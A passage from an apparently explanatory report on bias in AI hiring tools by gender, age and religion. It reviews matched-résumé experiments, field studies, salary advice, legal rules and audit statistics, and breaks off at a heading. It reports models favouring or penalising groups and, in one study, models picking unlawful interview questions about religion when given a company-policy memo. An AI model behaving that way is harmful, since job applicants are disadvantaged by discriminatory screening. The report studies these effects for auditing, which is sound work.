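The reversal after GPT-3.5-turbo suggests that older models favor men and newer ones favor women. In an experiment that seems to fit this pattern, Wilson and Caliskan placed 120 first names on more than 550 real résumés and had three models rank them for over 500 job listings (University of Washington, *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants’ names*, 2024). The models preferred men's names in 52% of the tests and women's in 11%, with no significant preference in the rest. The gap between men and women was smallest for White names.

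However, these models ranked résumés by their similarity to the job listing and were not asked to decide whom to hire. Their tendency to favor men therefore can't show how chatbots of the same period would have chosen.

Other chatbots from around 2023 did favor women. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026), which is based on a 2024 thesis, tested seven models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2. Taken together, the models were about 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé. The reversal that Gao and colleagues report depends on a single 2023 model, so it doesn't show that models of that generation generally favored men.

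The preference for women may have weakened since then. In the data from Gao and colleagues, women's average lead is 1.9 points for the five models the paper dates to 2024 and 0.3 points for the four from 2026. Leaving out Claude 3 Haiku reduces the 2024 average to 0.9 points. Among OpenAI's small models, women led by 1.85 points with GPT-4o-mini, but there was no detectable gap with GPT-5.4-mini. However, these are only a few models from different developers, and the newest dates from April 2026.

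Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant gender gap in hiring. Their test included newer models such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, but it could easily have missed a gap of half a point. None of these studies covers models released in the fall of 2026, so an employer using one of those models would need a new test.

### Does a clearer sign of gender change the result?

In Rozado's experiment, adding a line stating each candidate's gender raised the share of women chosen from 56.9% to 58.9%. Gerszberg and colleagues compared gendered first names with neutral names followed by pronouns. For two of the models they tested, the pay gap in men's favor was about twice as large with pronouns. A clearer gender cue can therefore strengthen a preference for either gender, but neither experiment shows it turning a preference for women into one for men.

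The way each study signaled gender doesn't explain the different sizes of the gaps very well either. Wang and colleagues stated gender outright, and models chose the woman about 53% of the time. Rozado signaled it with names, and models chose the woman 57% of the time. Differences in the models, résumés and instructions must account for at least some of that gap.

Listing pronouns can also affect which candidate a model chooses. When Rozado added them to only one candidate in each pair, the models chose that candidate 53% of the time. This helped both men and women. An auditor who added "she/her" to the women's résumés but left the men's unchanged would mistake part of this effect for a preference for women.

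### Does the task change the result?

When Rozado had the same models rate each CV separately from 1 to 10, women scored negligibly higher on average, and no single model's gap was significant. Such a small difference can still matter when a model must choose between two nearly equal candidates. This helps explain why Rozado found a large gap in paired choices, while Gao and colleagues, who presented candidates one at a time, mostly found gaps below one point.

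However, separate scores aren't always nearly equal. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), which tested five models in a Japanese setting, found that women's names raised scores by 0.16 points on average. Four of the models gave women significantly higher scores, and Llama 3.3 70B's difference was too small to be conclusive. One of the four was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had shown no gap on the US job postings. The experiments differ in too many ways to identify the cause, but a model that shows no gender gap in one test can still show one under different conditions.

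The preference may also depend on the job. The models Rozado tested favored women in all 70 professions, although the result for carpenters was not significant. The preference tended to be stronger in professions with more women (a correlation of 0.48). Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in pre-trained models, but it was no longer clear after post-training. The post-trained models favored women more strongly in better-paid occupations. There is some evidence, then, of occupational stereotypes, but stereotypes don't explain why the models would favor women in jobs that mostly men do.

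The wording of the job posting can also affect which gender scores higher. In the test by Kitahara and Yamaguchi, women scored lower when a posting used words such as "competitive" than when it used words such as "supportive." These are the average scores, on a scale from 1 to 10:

| Job posting | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive wording | 6.72 | 6.85 |
| Supportive wording | 7.53 | 7.11 |

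Men scored slightly higher with the competitive wording, and women scored higher with the supportive wording. The drop in women's scores was statistically significant, even when the models received the description without the job title. But the researchers did not directly test the difference between women and men, so the apparent reversal is only suggestive.

Gao and colleagues left out the job description, so their test could not detect an effect like this. Realistic detail might also strengthen a preference for women. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which adding realistic context produced interview-rate gaps of up to 12 points in favor of women and Black candidates.

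### Shortlists and salaries

Gerszberg and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that gender bias depends on what a model is asked. They asked the same models three questions about the same 120 résumés: how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire them, and how much to offer. In nearly all the results, the models rated women as more qualified and were more likely to hire them, but all the models except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less money.

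The researchers put each question in a separate request, so the lower offer can't be a reaction to the model's own decision to hire. The pay gap was fairly small, averaging less than three cents on the dollar across industries. The largest gap in any one industry was 11 cents, for Mistral in consulting.

A similar split appears in newer models. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, had four models advise job candidates on salary negotiations, using first names and pronouns to signal gender. Over 80,000 requests, every model recommended a higher target for men. Each of the four also appears in at least one of the tests of hiring decisions:

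| Model | Yes-or-no screening, US postings | Candidate scores, Japanese setting | Salary advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | No clear gap | Not tested | Higher for men |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No clear gap | Higher for women | Higher for men |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Favors women by 0.53 points | No clear gap | $1,594 higher for men |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Not tested | Higher for women | $15,915 higher for men |

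Because the models are the same, their age can't explain this pattern. The gender cue probably can't either, since all three experiments used names. One remaining difference is that Born and colleagues had the models advise a candidate rather than judge one for an employer. In that role, the models were also more likely to rank remote work and parental leave highly for women, and stock options and relocation assistance highly for men.

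Nobody has yet shown why salary estimates and hiring decisions differ in this way. The estimates may reflect men's higher pay in the training text, while post-training may have more influence on decisions that look like a test of fairness. Gerszberg and colleagues suspect that models overcompensate when a question seems to risk a biased answer. Comparing salary estimates from the same models before and after post-training would help test this, but none of these studies did so.

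A gap in a model's salary estimates affects candidate filtering only if the employer uses those estimates. Higher estimates for men would favor men if the employer ranks applicants by estimated market value, but would favor women if it rejects applicants who seem too expensive.

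## What the tests find on age

Age is harder to test than gender, and researchers have tested it less often. Experiments on human employers show that older applicants, especially older women, receive fewer callbacks. The evidence on language models is mixed. In one experiment, post-training made most models less likely to pick older applicants. But ChatGPT has given older applicants higher scores, and models generally reject the statement that younger workers are better hires. Much of this disagreement comes from researchers giving the models different tasks.

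### Older applicants usually have more experience

An auditor can test for gender bias by changing only the first name on a résumé, but changing an applicant's age from 30 to 50 also adds 20 years of history to explain. If both applicants list eight years of relevant work, the older one seems to have spent two more decades in unrelated work or out of work. If each has a career typical of their age, they differ in qualifications as well as age.

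Suppose a filter gives one point for each year of relevant experience, up to 15. It subtracts two points for a long unexplained gap and five points for being 50 or older.

| Applicant | Experience | Gap | Age | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30, eight years of experience | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Aged 50, eight years of experience and a gap | 8 | −2 | −5 | 1 |
| Aged 50, 28 years of experience | 15 | 0 | −5 | 10 |

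The true penalty for age is five points, but neither comparison measures it correctly. With equal experience, the older applicant scores seven points lower, because the test counts the effect of a 20-year break from work as part of the age penalty. With typical careers, the older applicant scores two points higher, so the filter seems to favor age, but it still penalizes the older applicant, whose career would have earned 15 points without the penalty. The auditor can't fix this by giving the younger applicant the same break, because a 30-year-old hasn't had time for one.

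Giving test applicants equal experience can also hide a rule that harms older applicants. *Prime Years, Hidden Bias* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the job advertisement behind *Kleber v. CareFusion*, which asked for three to seven years of experience ("no more than 7 years"). If an auditor gives the older and younger applicants five years each, both meet the requirement, even though a typical 50-year-old would have too much experience to qualify.

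### How human employers treat older applicants

Earlier experimenters often gave older applicants a gap in employment or some experience in an unrelated field, so that their relevant experience matched that of younger applicants. Neumark, Burn and Button instead varied the older applicants' experience in *Is It Harder for Older Workers to Find Jobs?* (2019). They sent more than 40,000 applications to US employers from invented applicants who were about 30, 50 or 65 years old. Some of the older applicants had as much experience as their age would suggest, and others had only as much as the young applicants. Some had recently moved to less demanding work, as many people do before they retire.

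Older applicants have had more time to acquire skills, or fail to, so they may differ more from one another in ways a résumé doesn't show. An employer looking for exceptional candidates might call back more older applicants in the hope of finding one, which could hide discrimination. To correct for this, the researchers varied the skills listed on the résumés and measured how much those skills affected callbacks in each age group. A weaker effect suggests that employers expect more variation they can't see.

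They found strong evidence of discrimination against older women, particularly those near retirement age, and considerably less against older men. The gap was large among women applying for administrative jobs:

| Approximate age | Callback rate | Ratio to the youngest group |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 14.4% | 1.00 |
| 50 | 10.3% | 0.72 |
| 65 | 7.6% | 0.53 |

A review of nearly all the correspondence experiments published between 2005 and 2020, cited by Keita and colleagues, found that discrimination against older candidates was at least as severe as discrimination against ethnic minorities.

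Yu and colleagues avoided the matching problem by comparing real applicants who were only one year apart in age. They analyzed 14 million applications to 451,692 jobs on Liepin, a Chinese recruitment website, between 2018 and 2021. Recruiters there first see a card with the applicant's name, gender, age, location, education, years of experience, job title and current employer. They then decide whether to open the full résumé. The researchers had the information on the card, so they could compare similar applicants for the same job.

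Between the ages of 31 and 50, each additional year made a recruiter 1.47% less likely to open the résumé. The drop was larger at 40 (3.22%) and 50 (4.70%). Once a recruiter had opened the résumé, each extra year also made them 1.66% less likely to shortlist or save it. As a check, the researchers followed individual applicants for 30 days around the change in their listed age, a period too short for their experience to change much, and the results were consistent with the main finding.

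A penalty of 1.47% is too small for most audits to notice, but it accumulates. If it applied equally in each of the 20 years, the chance of having a résumé opened at 50, relative to the chance at 30, would be

$$(1 - 0.0147)^{20} \approx 0.74$$

That is a loss of about a quarter. The calculation compares people with the same experience, so it doesn't predict what happens to a typical 50-year-old, whose longer career may help. The penalty started earlier for women than for men and was stronger for jobs that drew more applications. People made these decisions, but a classifier trained on which résumés they opened could learn the same preference.

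### Direct tests of language models

Many of the large matched-résumé tests of language models can't detect age bias because they don't vary age. Gao and colleagues, for instance, gave both candidates in each pair the same age.

The experiment by Bone and colleagues on ten models, described earlier, varied age and found that post-training lowered older applicants' chances in eight of them. This is the most direct evidence that language models can disadvantage older applicants. But graduation year was the only sign of age, and an earlier year did not come with a longer career, so the models may have reacted partly to the unexplained years. Post-training also made models better at judging qualifications, and some of the drop could have come because they paid more attention to those years. Repeating the experiment with careers typical of each age would help separate a reaction to age from a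 reaction to the unexplained years.

A first name alone can suggest an applicant's age, since Donald sounds older than Cayden. In *The Impact of Name Age Perception on Job Recommendations in LLMs*, Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025) tested six models with 117 American names and 30 occupations. The models favored older-sounding names for senior roles and younger-sounding names for jobs mostly done by young people. An average across all occupations could therefore show little bias even if the models steered both groups toward stereotyped jobs.

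The models responded to how old a name sounds, which doesn't always match the applicant's age. They might rate a young man named after his grandfather as better suited to a senior role than to the jobs his friends are applying for. This could also distort tests of gender bias, because if the women's names in a test sound younger than the men's, part of the measured gender gap may be due to perceived age.

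Names are a weak signal of age, though, because most real résumés also contain dates. These results don't show how a model would treat an older-sounding name on a recent graduate's résumé.

### The résumés that ChatGPT wrote and scored

In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) studied a stereotype that combines age and gender, using nearly 1.4 million images and videos from sources including Google, Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr and YouTube. They found that women appeared younger than men. For images of celebrities with public birth dates, this difference didn't depend on guesses about age. On IMDb, the women were 6.5 years younger on average. US census data show no clear age difference between men and women in the workforce.

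The researchers found a similar pattern in text when they measured how closely GPT-2 Large, an early language model, associated 3,495 occupations and social roles with gender and age. The roles it linked more closely with men were usually also linked more closely with older people, with a correlation of 0.87.

To find out whether this would affect résumés, the researchers had ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) write some in June 2024. They chose 16 women's and 16 men's names that were similar in popularity and in the ethnicity and age they suggested. They requested 20 résumés for each name in each of 54 occupations, 34,560 in all. The instructions asked for a date of birth, a graduation date and the total years of relevant experience, so ChatGPT had to invent all three.

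On average, ChatGPT gave women ages 1.6 years lower than men in the same occupation. Women's graduation dates were 1.3 years more recent, and they had 0.92 fewer years of experience. Since the requests for men and women differed only in the name, these differences are good evidence that the name affected what ChatGPT wrote.

The researchers then had ChatGPT score every résumé from 1 to 100 for its quality and fit with the job. Scores rose with age, more steeply for men. Older men received the highest scores, but young women scored higher than young men.

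These scores are much weaker evidence of age bias, because the older candidates were not matched with the younger ones on experience. The analysis accounted for occupation and name, but ChatGPT might have given a 55-year-old a higher score for having worked longer. In the earlier example, the 50-year-old with a full career outscored the 30-year-old even though the filter penalized age. ChatGPT could therefore have scored older applicants higher whether it favored age, ignored it or penalized it.

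Stanford's summary of the research, *Researchers uncover AI bias against older working women*, reports that older men received higher ratings "even when based on the same initial information." That information was the request to write a résumé. The men's and women's résumés that ChatGPT then scored contained different ages and amounts of experience.

The effect of age was also small. Age had a correlation of 0.27 with the scores, so it accounted for about 7% of the variation. After the researchers controlled for occupation and name, the estimated effect was 0.04, apparently in points per year of age. At that rate, 20 more years would add less than one point out of 100.

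A filter normally reads résumés that applicants have written, so the invented ages would not affect them directly. Those ages could matter if a filter guessed at missing information, such as a woman's experience when her résumé left out the dates. To test how ChatGPT judges applicants, the researchers would need to change only the name on each résumé, then change the age using both kinds of career history.

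### Stated opinions about older workers

*BiasLab*, the study that presented ten models with opposing statements about career gaps, did the same for age. One statement was "Organizations benefit more from hiring younger workers than older workers," and the other reversed the two groups. Each model responded to each statement 30 times in each of 12 languages. The researchers converted the responses to a scale from −2 for strong disagreement to +2 for strong agreement, then calculated

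$$\text{lean toward older workers} = \frac{\text{score for "older is better"} - \text{score for "younger is better"}}{2}$$

Nine of the ten models leaned toward older workers. The paper's abstract says all ten did, but its results show MiMo V2 Flash leaning very slightly the other way, by an amount that could be due to chance. The size of the lean varied widely, and so did the answers behind it, as four of the models show:

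| Model | "Younger is better" | "Older is better" | Lean toward older workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.94 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −1.12 | −0.03 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.47 | −0.91 | 0.28 |
| MiMo V2 Flash | −0.88 | −1.02 | −0.07 |

GPT-5.2 disagreed with both statements, and its "lean" is entirely due to disagreeing more strongly with the one favoring younger workers. Every model except Llama 4 Maverick disagreed with both statements on average, though Gemini 3 Flash was almost neutral about the second. *BiasLab* describes most of the models as weakly endorsing older workers and Llama 4 Maverick as rejecting both statements. Its scoring formula implies the opposite, because it reverses the sign of the answers to the second statement. The table here restores the original signs.

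A model that rejects both statements may still favor younger applicants. The statements mention age openly, so they are likely to trigger what the model learned in post-training about treating groups equally. On a résumé, the only sign of age may be a graduation date. If an employer asks the model to choose one of two candidates, it also can't reject both options. And the model's opinion about organizations in general doesn't determine how much weight it will give a 1998 degree when the job calls for recent technical skills.

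Even a chatbot's stated opinion on age can change with the question. Blackham (2026), in *Over 45 and looking for a job?*, describes telling ChatGPT that she was a technology employer who wanted workers with "enthusiasm and new ideas" and asking what age group to employ. It suggested people aged 21 to 30 and mid-career professionals aged 30 to 45. When she repeated the test some months later, it suggested "30s–50s."

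Blackham, a law professor at the University of Melbourne, concludes that ChatGPT is biased by age. The first answer would be bad advice for an employer. But the question invited an age range, and two answers that differ this much can't establish a stable preference. Researchers could learn more by asking the same question many times and comparing the answers with those for an employer who wants "reliability and good judgment." Neither answer shows how ChatGPT would score an older person's résumé.

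ChatGPT also offered to write a job advertisement, which included the phrases "fail fast," "fast-moving" and "a fresh perspective." Blackham thinks such language would discourage older people from applying. Yu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people began to avoid jobs with ageist advertisements at around age 35. An audit of the employer's filter would miss this effect, because people who never apply don't appear in its data.

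### Harm hidden in a broad age group

US law protects workers aged 40 and over, so it seems natural to compare them with everyone younger. But the callback rates from the administrative jobs fell between 50 and 65 as well as between 30 and 50, and a single group of people over 40 can hide this. Suppose a filter produces these results:

| Age | Applicants | Passed | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
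|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 400 | 200 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 40 to 54 | 300 | 144 | 48% | 0.96 |
| 55 or over | 100 | 30 | 30% | 0.60 |
| *All aged 40 or over* | *400* | *174* | *43.5%* | *0.87* |

The ratio for all applicants aged 40 or over is 0.87, which is above the four-fifths threshold, and the gap isn't statistically significant (*z* = 1.84). But the ratio for applicants aged 55 or over is only 0.60, and that gap is unlikely to be due to chance (*z* = 3.59). If they had passed at the same rate as applicants under 40, 20 more of them would have gone through.

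The combined ratio looks acceptable because three-quarters of the applicants aged 40 or over are under 55. If the numbers were reversed, with 100 applicants aged 40 to 54 and 300 aged 55 or over, the same selection rates would give a combined ratio of 0.69, and the filter would fail the four-fifths test.

Age limits like those alleged at iTutorGroup would also not affect applicants in their forties. Reporting results separately for men and women would help too, since both the field experiments and the Chinese data suggest that age affects them differently. An employer may have to do this analysis voluntarily, because some laws that require bias audits don't cover age.

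Narrower age bands contain fewer people, which makes real differences harder to detect. They also require more comparisons, and each comparison is another chance of a false alarm. An auditor can limit the risk of false alarms by choosing the bands before seeing the results and correcting for the number of comparisons.

US courts disagree about whether the oldest applicants in this example could base a disparate-impact claim on their own results. In *Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass Works* (2017), a layoff case, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit allowed workers aged 50 and over to bring such a claim. It reasoned that the Age Discrimination in Employment Act forbids discrimination because of age, so treating people in their forties well does not excuse a policy that harms people in their fifties.

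The Second, Sixth and Eighth Circuits have rejected claims of this kind. Their concerns included plaintiffs searching for whichever age cutoff made an employer look worst, and employers having to balance their decisions across an endless number of age groups. The Third Circuit thought courts could deal with the first problem by excluding unreliable statistics. In a court that rejects subgroup claims, the filter in the example would probably survive a disparate-impact challenge, because the comparison would have to include everyone aged 40 or over.

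The dispute doesn't affect claims of disparate treatment. A filter that deliberately rejects everyone over 60 is unlawful even if it treats 45-year-olds well. The appeals courts' rulings also don't bind the California court hearing the Workday case, where the collective includes everyone aged 40 and over. If Workday's tools disadvantage only applicants in their sixties, the effect could fail to show up in a comparison based on the whole collective.

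## What the tests find on religion

There is much less direct evidence on how candidate filters treat religion than on how they treat gender. Experiments on human employers show that Muslim applicants get fewer callbacks in several European countries, but tests of language models often leave religion out or vary something related to it, such as ethnicity or caste. A 2026 benchmark does cover religion in hiring, but it was published with placeholder numbers. A filter can also exclude religious applicants without detecting their faith, by asking whether they can work on Saturdays.

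### Field experiments on Muslim applicants

Di Stasio, Lancee and colleagues (2019), in *Muslim by default or religious discrimination?*, compared how employers in five countries responded to invented applicants. Between July 2016 and December 2017, the researchers sent 7,284 applications for six occupations, from cook to software developer. Some applicants belonged to the country's majority group. The others had roots in one of 15 countries with sizeable Muslim populations but had gone to school in the country where they were applying for work. Each employer received only one application, which made the experiment harder to notice.

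Every applicant had done volunteer work relevant to the job at a community center. A cook, for example, had helped prepare meals for open days. For some of the minority applicants, the researchers described the center as Muslim instead of local. The table shows how often employers showed any interest.

| Country | Majority, local center | Minority, local center | Minority, Muslim center | Effect of "Muslim," in points |
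|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 50.6% | 44.3% | 40.6% | −4.7 |
| Netherlands | 53.4% | 40.8% | 35.3% | −3.4 |
| Norway | 32.2% | 16.6% | 10.9% | −6.0 |
| Spain | 17.2% | 19.2% | 16.3% | −3.2 |
| UK | 24.2% | 13.9% | 12.4% | −1.4 |

The last column adjusts for occupation and for whether the applicant was born abroad, so it differs slightly from the gap between the two columns before it. Across all five countries, the word "Muslim" lowered the callback rate by 3.7 points, with similar effects for men and women. Only Norway's estimate is statistically significant by itself. But the estimated callback rate fell in all five countries, and Germany's drop was nearly as large as Norway's, so the data don't show that employers outside Norway ignored religion.

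To check whether employers were reacting to any mention of religion, the researchers also had some minority applicants volunteer at a Christian center. They compared applicants from nine countries with many Christians and many Muslims. Volunteering at the Muslim center significantly reduced callbacks, but volunteering at the Christian one did not.

Experiments in France have found larger gaps. For *Has France a Problem with Muslims?*, Valfort (2017) answered more than 6,200 job advertisements with applications from Muslims and Christians of the same national origin. When the applicants were not religious, Muslims were at no significant disadvantage. When applicants stressed their religion, Muslims did worse and Christians did better, so a religious Muslim had to send twice as many applications as a religious Christian to get a callback. Di Stasio and colleagues describe another French experiment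 in which Catholic Senegalese women were 2.5 times as likely as Muslim Senegalese women to hear back.

### What a name reveals besides religion

An auditor in Norway who compared only majority and minority names would have found callback rates of 32.2% and 16.6%, respectively, but couldn't have told whether employers disliked the minority applicants' origins or assumed that they were Muslim. Di Stasio and colleagues call this assumption "Muslim by default." Adding the word "Muslim" while keeping the applicant's origin the same isolates the effect of an explicit sign of religion. That effect may understate religious discrimination, because some employers had probably already guessed the applicant's religion from the name.

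The problem is hard to avoid in Europe because most Muslim immigrants to any one country come from the same part of the world. Origin also matters separately. After adjustment for the type of community center, the callback rate for minority applicants with roots in the Middle East or North Africa was 5.8 percentage points lower than for those with roots in Eastern Europe. For those with roots in sub-Saharan Africa, the gap was 6.9 points.

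An auditor can signal religion in other ways, but each cue may also tell the filter something else:

| Cue | Example | What else it may suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Name | A typically Muslim first name and surname | Ethnicity, national origin, social class |
| Stated faith | "I am a practicing Muslim" | Poor judgment about what belongs in an application |
| Volunteering | Cooking at a Muslim community center | Useful experience, ties to a community |
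| Dress in a photograph | A headscarf | Strict religious practice |

The best comparison keeps these other meanings the same for both applicants, as the matched community centers did. Photographs should show the same woman with and without a headscarf, though this only works if the filter processes images. In *Discrimination Unveiled*, Fernández-Reino, Di Stasio and Veit used both volunteering and a headscarf as cues to study how employers in Germany, the Netherlands and Spain treat Muslim women. The two cues help separate a reaction to Muslims in general from a reaction to a visible religious practice.

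A test of a language model could change "local" to "Muslim" just as easily. Under the same assumptions as the earlier gender calculation, roughly 300 pairs would be enough to detect a gap of 3.7 points.

### A benchmark with placeholder results

Language models have a history of associating Muslims with violence. In 2021, Abid and colleagues found that GPT-3 completed "Two Muslims walked into a" with violent text in about 66% of trials. But GPT-3 is now very old, and a stereotype in a story doesn't show how a model would score a résumé.

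*MIRAGE* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) presents a benchmark that includes a hiring task. A model rates a candidate from 1 to 5 for a project manager job that requires three to seven years of experience and preferably a professional certificate. The candidate has five years of experience, has led a successful product launch and has completed only an employer's internal certification program. Either a 3 or a 4 would be reasonable, so a preference could affect the score. The test changes only the candidate's name, using names that people associate with Muslims, Christians, Jews, Hindus or secular people.

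The paper's numbers are not evidence about any model, although its abstract states that six leading models treated Muslims worse in decisions such as these. The main results table is labeled "illustrative placeholders," the charts await "experimental replication," and the limitations section also describes the numerical results as placeholders. Someone who read only the abstract would not know this.

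Real numbers could also mislead, because of how the benchmark measures bias. Its main measure rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1 and averages the absolute difference within each pair:

$$\Delta = 100 \times \text{average of } |s_{\text{Muslim}} - s_{\text{other}}|$$

Suppose a model ignores names entirely but can't decide between a 3 and a 4, so it gives each score half the time at random. One step on the five-point scale is worth 25 percentage points. The four possible results are equally likely:

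| Score with Muslim name | Score with Christian name | Absolute difference | Signed difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 25 | −25 |
| 4 | 3 | 25 | 25 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| *Average* | | *12.5* | *0* |

The absolute measure shows a gap of 12.5 points even though the model has no preference. Averaging the benchmark's five answers to each prompt before comparing the names would reduce this false gap to about 6 points. Borderline résumés make the problem worse because a model's score is most likely to vary on them.

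The signed difference averages zero here because random variation favors each name equally often. It would be negative if the model consistently scored Muslims lower. Mohammad and Sheikh also plan to report a signed version, which readers should use to judge the direction of any bias. Opposite biases in different jobs can still cancel out in a signed average, so an auditor should also report results by job. If two sets of Christian names show as large an absolute difference as Muslim and Christian names do, religion probably isn't the cause.

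Even then, the hiring task would not separate religion from ethnicity, because the name is its only cue.

### Tests of ethnicity and caste

Some experiments come close to testing religion. Keita and colleagues included Arab versions of their résumés, but these signaled ethnicity through a name, an affiliation and a language. *HALF* (2025) adds phrases such as "Arab female software engineer", which also signal ethnicity, to real résumés from a technology job site. Many Arabs are Christian and most Muslims are not Arab, so neither design can isolate a reaction to Islam.

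In India, *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested whether surnames associated with caste affect a model's decisions. The researchers made 80 versions of each of 210 résumés, covering 14 jobs, by adding Indian first names and surnames. Some surnames belonged to Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which India's constitution protects. Across four open-weight models, the researchers found no significant relationship between the type of surname and a candidate's score or chance of being shortlisted.

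The researchers found large gaps between individual names. After they removed two required qualifications from a résumé for an IT job, one model scored "Pooja Nadar" at 55 and "Pooja Duraisamy" at 78. On a résumé for a senior legal job, a different model scored "Sneha Yadav" at 78 and "Sneha Jha" at 55. The researchers associated Nadar and Yadav with the protected groups, so the two gaps are in opposite directions. The average absolute gap is 23 points, and the average signed gap is zero.

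With so many versions of each résumé, some of the widest gaps will probably be due to chance. Repeating the test with the same names would show which gaps persist. A persistent gap would matter to the applicant even if the model treated the two groups equally on average.

Roy and colleagues also summarize two earlier Indian studies with conflicting results. Rao and colleagues changed the names in interview transcripts to suggest different genders, castes and regions, and found no significant effect. Zaveri and Shah found that models shortlisted people with dominant-caste names more often. Neither study varied religion, so they don't show how a model would treat a Muslim, Sikh or Christian applicant in India. An auditor could compare names associated with different religions within one Indian state to keep nationality and region the same, although the names might still suggest caste.

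### Filters that ask about weekends

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and the filter rejects anyone who can't work Saturdays. Ten of the 100 Jewish applicants keep the Sabbath. Among everyone else, 10% are unavailable for other reasons.

| Applicants | Number | Passed | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not Jewish | 900 | 810 | 90% | 1.00 |
| Jewish, don't keep the Sabbath | 90 | 81 | 90% | 1.00 |
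| Jewish, keep the Sabbath | 10 | 0 | 0% | 0.00 |
| *All Jewish applicants* | *100* | *81* | *81%* | *0.90* |

The filter rejects every Sabbath observer, yet the ratio for Jewish applicants as a whole is 0.90. An outcome audit could easily miss this even if the employer had data on religion, which the law may limit it from collecting. A matched-résumé test that changed only names would also miss it, as it would miss a rule about career gaps. The easiest way to find the problem is to read the application form and check what the software does with each answer.

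The EEOC's *Guidelines on Discrimination Because of Religion* (1980), still in the federal code in July 2026, state that asking about availability before selecting applicants tends to exclude people with certain religious practices. The agency considers such questions a violation of Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination, unless the employer can show that the questions did not exclude people who needed an accommodation or that business necessity justified them.

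The guidelines suggest that employers instead state the normal working hours, tell applicants that they need not mention absences for religious practices, and ask whether they are otherwise available. Employers would ask about religious needs only after offering someone the job. They must then accommodate those needs, for example by allowing shift swaps or flexible hours, unless doing so would cause undue hardship. The guidelines still define undue hardship as more than a minimal cost, but the Supreme Court set a higher standard in *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023).

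A knockout question about Saturday work lets the software reject an applicant before anyone considers a shift swap. If the employer needs everyone on Saturdays, it may be able to justify the rule. But a filter that applies the same question to every vacancy will also reject people for jobs where a colleague could easily have covered the shift.

California has more specific rules for software. According to Weintraub Tobin's *Are You Asking Applicants When They Can't Work?* (2021), a question about scheduling must make clear that applicants don't have to disclose restrictions related to religion, disability or a medical condition. The rules at that time covered online tools that limit or screen out applicants because of their schedules. The 2025 version also covers tools that rank or prioritize them, as the law firm Ogletree Deakins explains. Moving Sabbath observers to the bottom of a long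 list can have the same effect as rejecting them. An employer can defend such a tool if it is job-related, is necessary for the business and lets applicants request an accommodation, according to CalChamber's *Applications for Employment*.

Employers may also use a language model to choose interview questions. Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt (2026), in *HireWatch*, asked 18 models to pick 25 questions from a list of 200. Fifty of the questions were unlawful under US federal rules, including 11 about religion, such as which days a candidate worships. A random selection would average 25% unlawful questions. When the prompt described only the job, at most 6.6% of any model's choices were unlawful. The share rose sharply for many models when a memo said company policy required interviewers to assess certain personal matters. Gemini 2.5 Pro's share rose from zero to 63.4%, while that of human HR professionals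 rose from 1.2% to 11.6%.

The question about religious holidays was among the unlawful questions that models chose most often under pressure, perhaps because it sounds like ordinary scheduling. Telling the models to follow the law and naming the relevant statutes reduced the share of unlawful questions under the company-policy memo by a median of 10.6 percentage points. The experiment tested which questions models chose, not how they decided about candidates, but an applicant's answer about religious holidays could give a later filter direct information about their religion.

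## What audits of deployed systems find in real hiring data

A matched-résumé test measures how a filter's output changes when one detail of a résumé changes. The number of real applicants affected depends on who applies, for which jobs, and where the employer sets the cutoff. Suppose a filter takes 0.02 off every woman's score and passes anyone above 0.50. The penalty changes the result only for women who would otherwise have scored between 0.50 and 0.52. It lowers women's selection rate by one percentage point if 1% of female applicants are in that range, and by 15 points if 15% are.

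An outcome audit avoids this problem by counting the filter's actual decisions. But real applicants differ in many ways besides gender, religion or age, so it is harder to work out what caused a gap between groups.

### Four million applications to one vendor

The study of pymetrics by Bommasani and colleagues was the first to follow applicants across many employers using the same vendor. It covers 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, between December 2018 and December 2022. All the applicants played the vendor's assessment games. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could have confidential company information removed from the paper, but it couldn't block or edit the findings.

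Applicants compete for a particular job, and the US guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule call for a comparison job by job. The vendor's own researchers had earlier combined the results for all positions and found no gap large enough to call for scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues also found none when they pooled their data, in which pymetrics recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90.

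An example with gender shows how much this matters:

| | Men who pass | Women who pass | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Job B | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 |
| *Both jobs* | *100 of 200* | *100 of 200* | *1.00* |

Each job fails the four-fifths test, and each gap is statistically significant (*z* = 2.83). The two gaps cancel out when the jobs are pooled. If Job A is for engineers and Job B is for office assistants, the filter is steering men and women into different work, and the pooled figures don't show it.

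Pooling data from different jobs can also create a gap that exists in neither job. Suppose one job draws 300 men and 100 women and 80% of each group pass, while another draws 100 men and 300 women and 20% of each group pass. The pooled selection rates are 65% for men and 35% for women, a ratio of 0.54, only because more women applied for the job that is harder to get. Bommasani and colleagues point out that New York City's official example for its compulsory bias audits appears to merge data from different positions and even different employers.

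### Testing hundreds of positions

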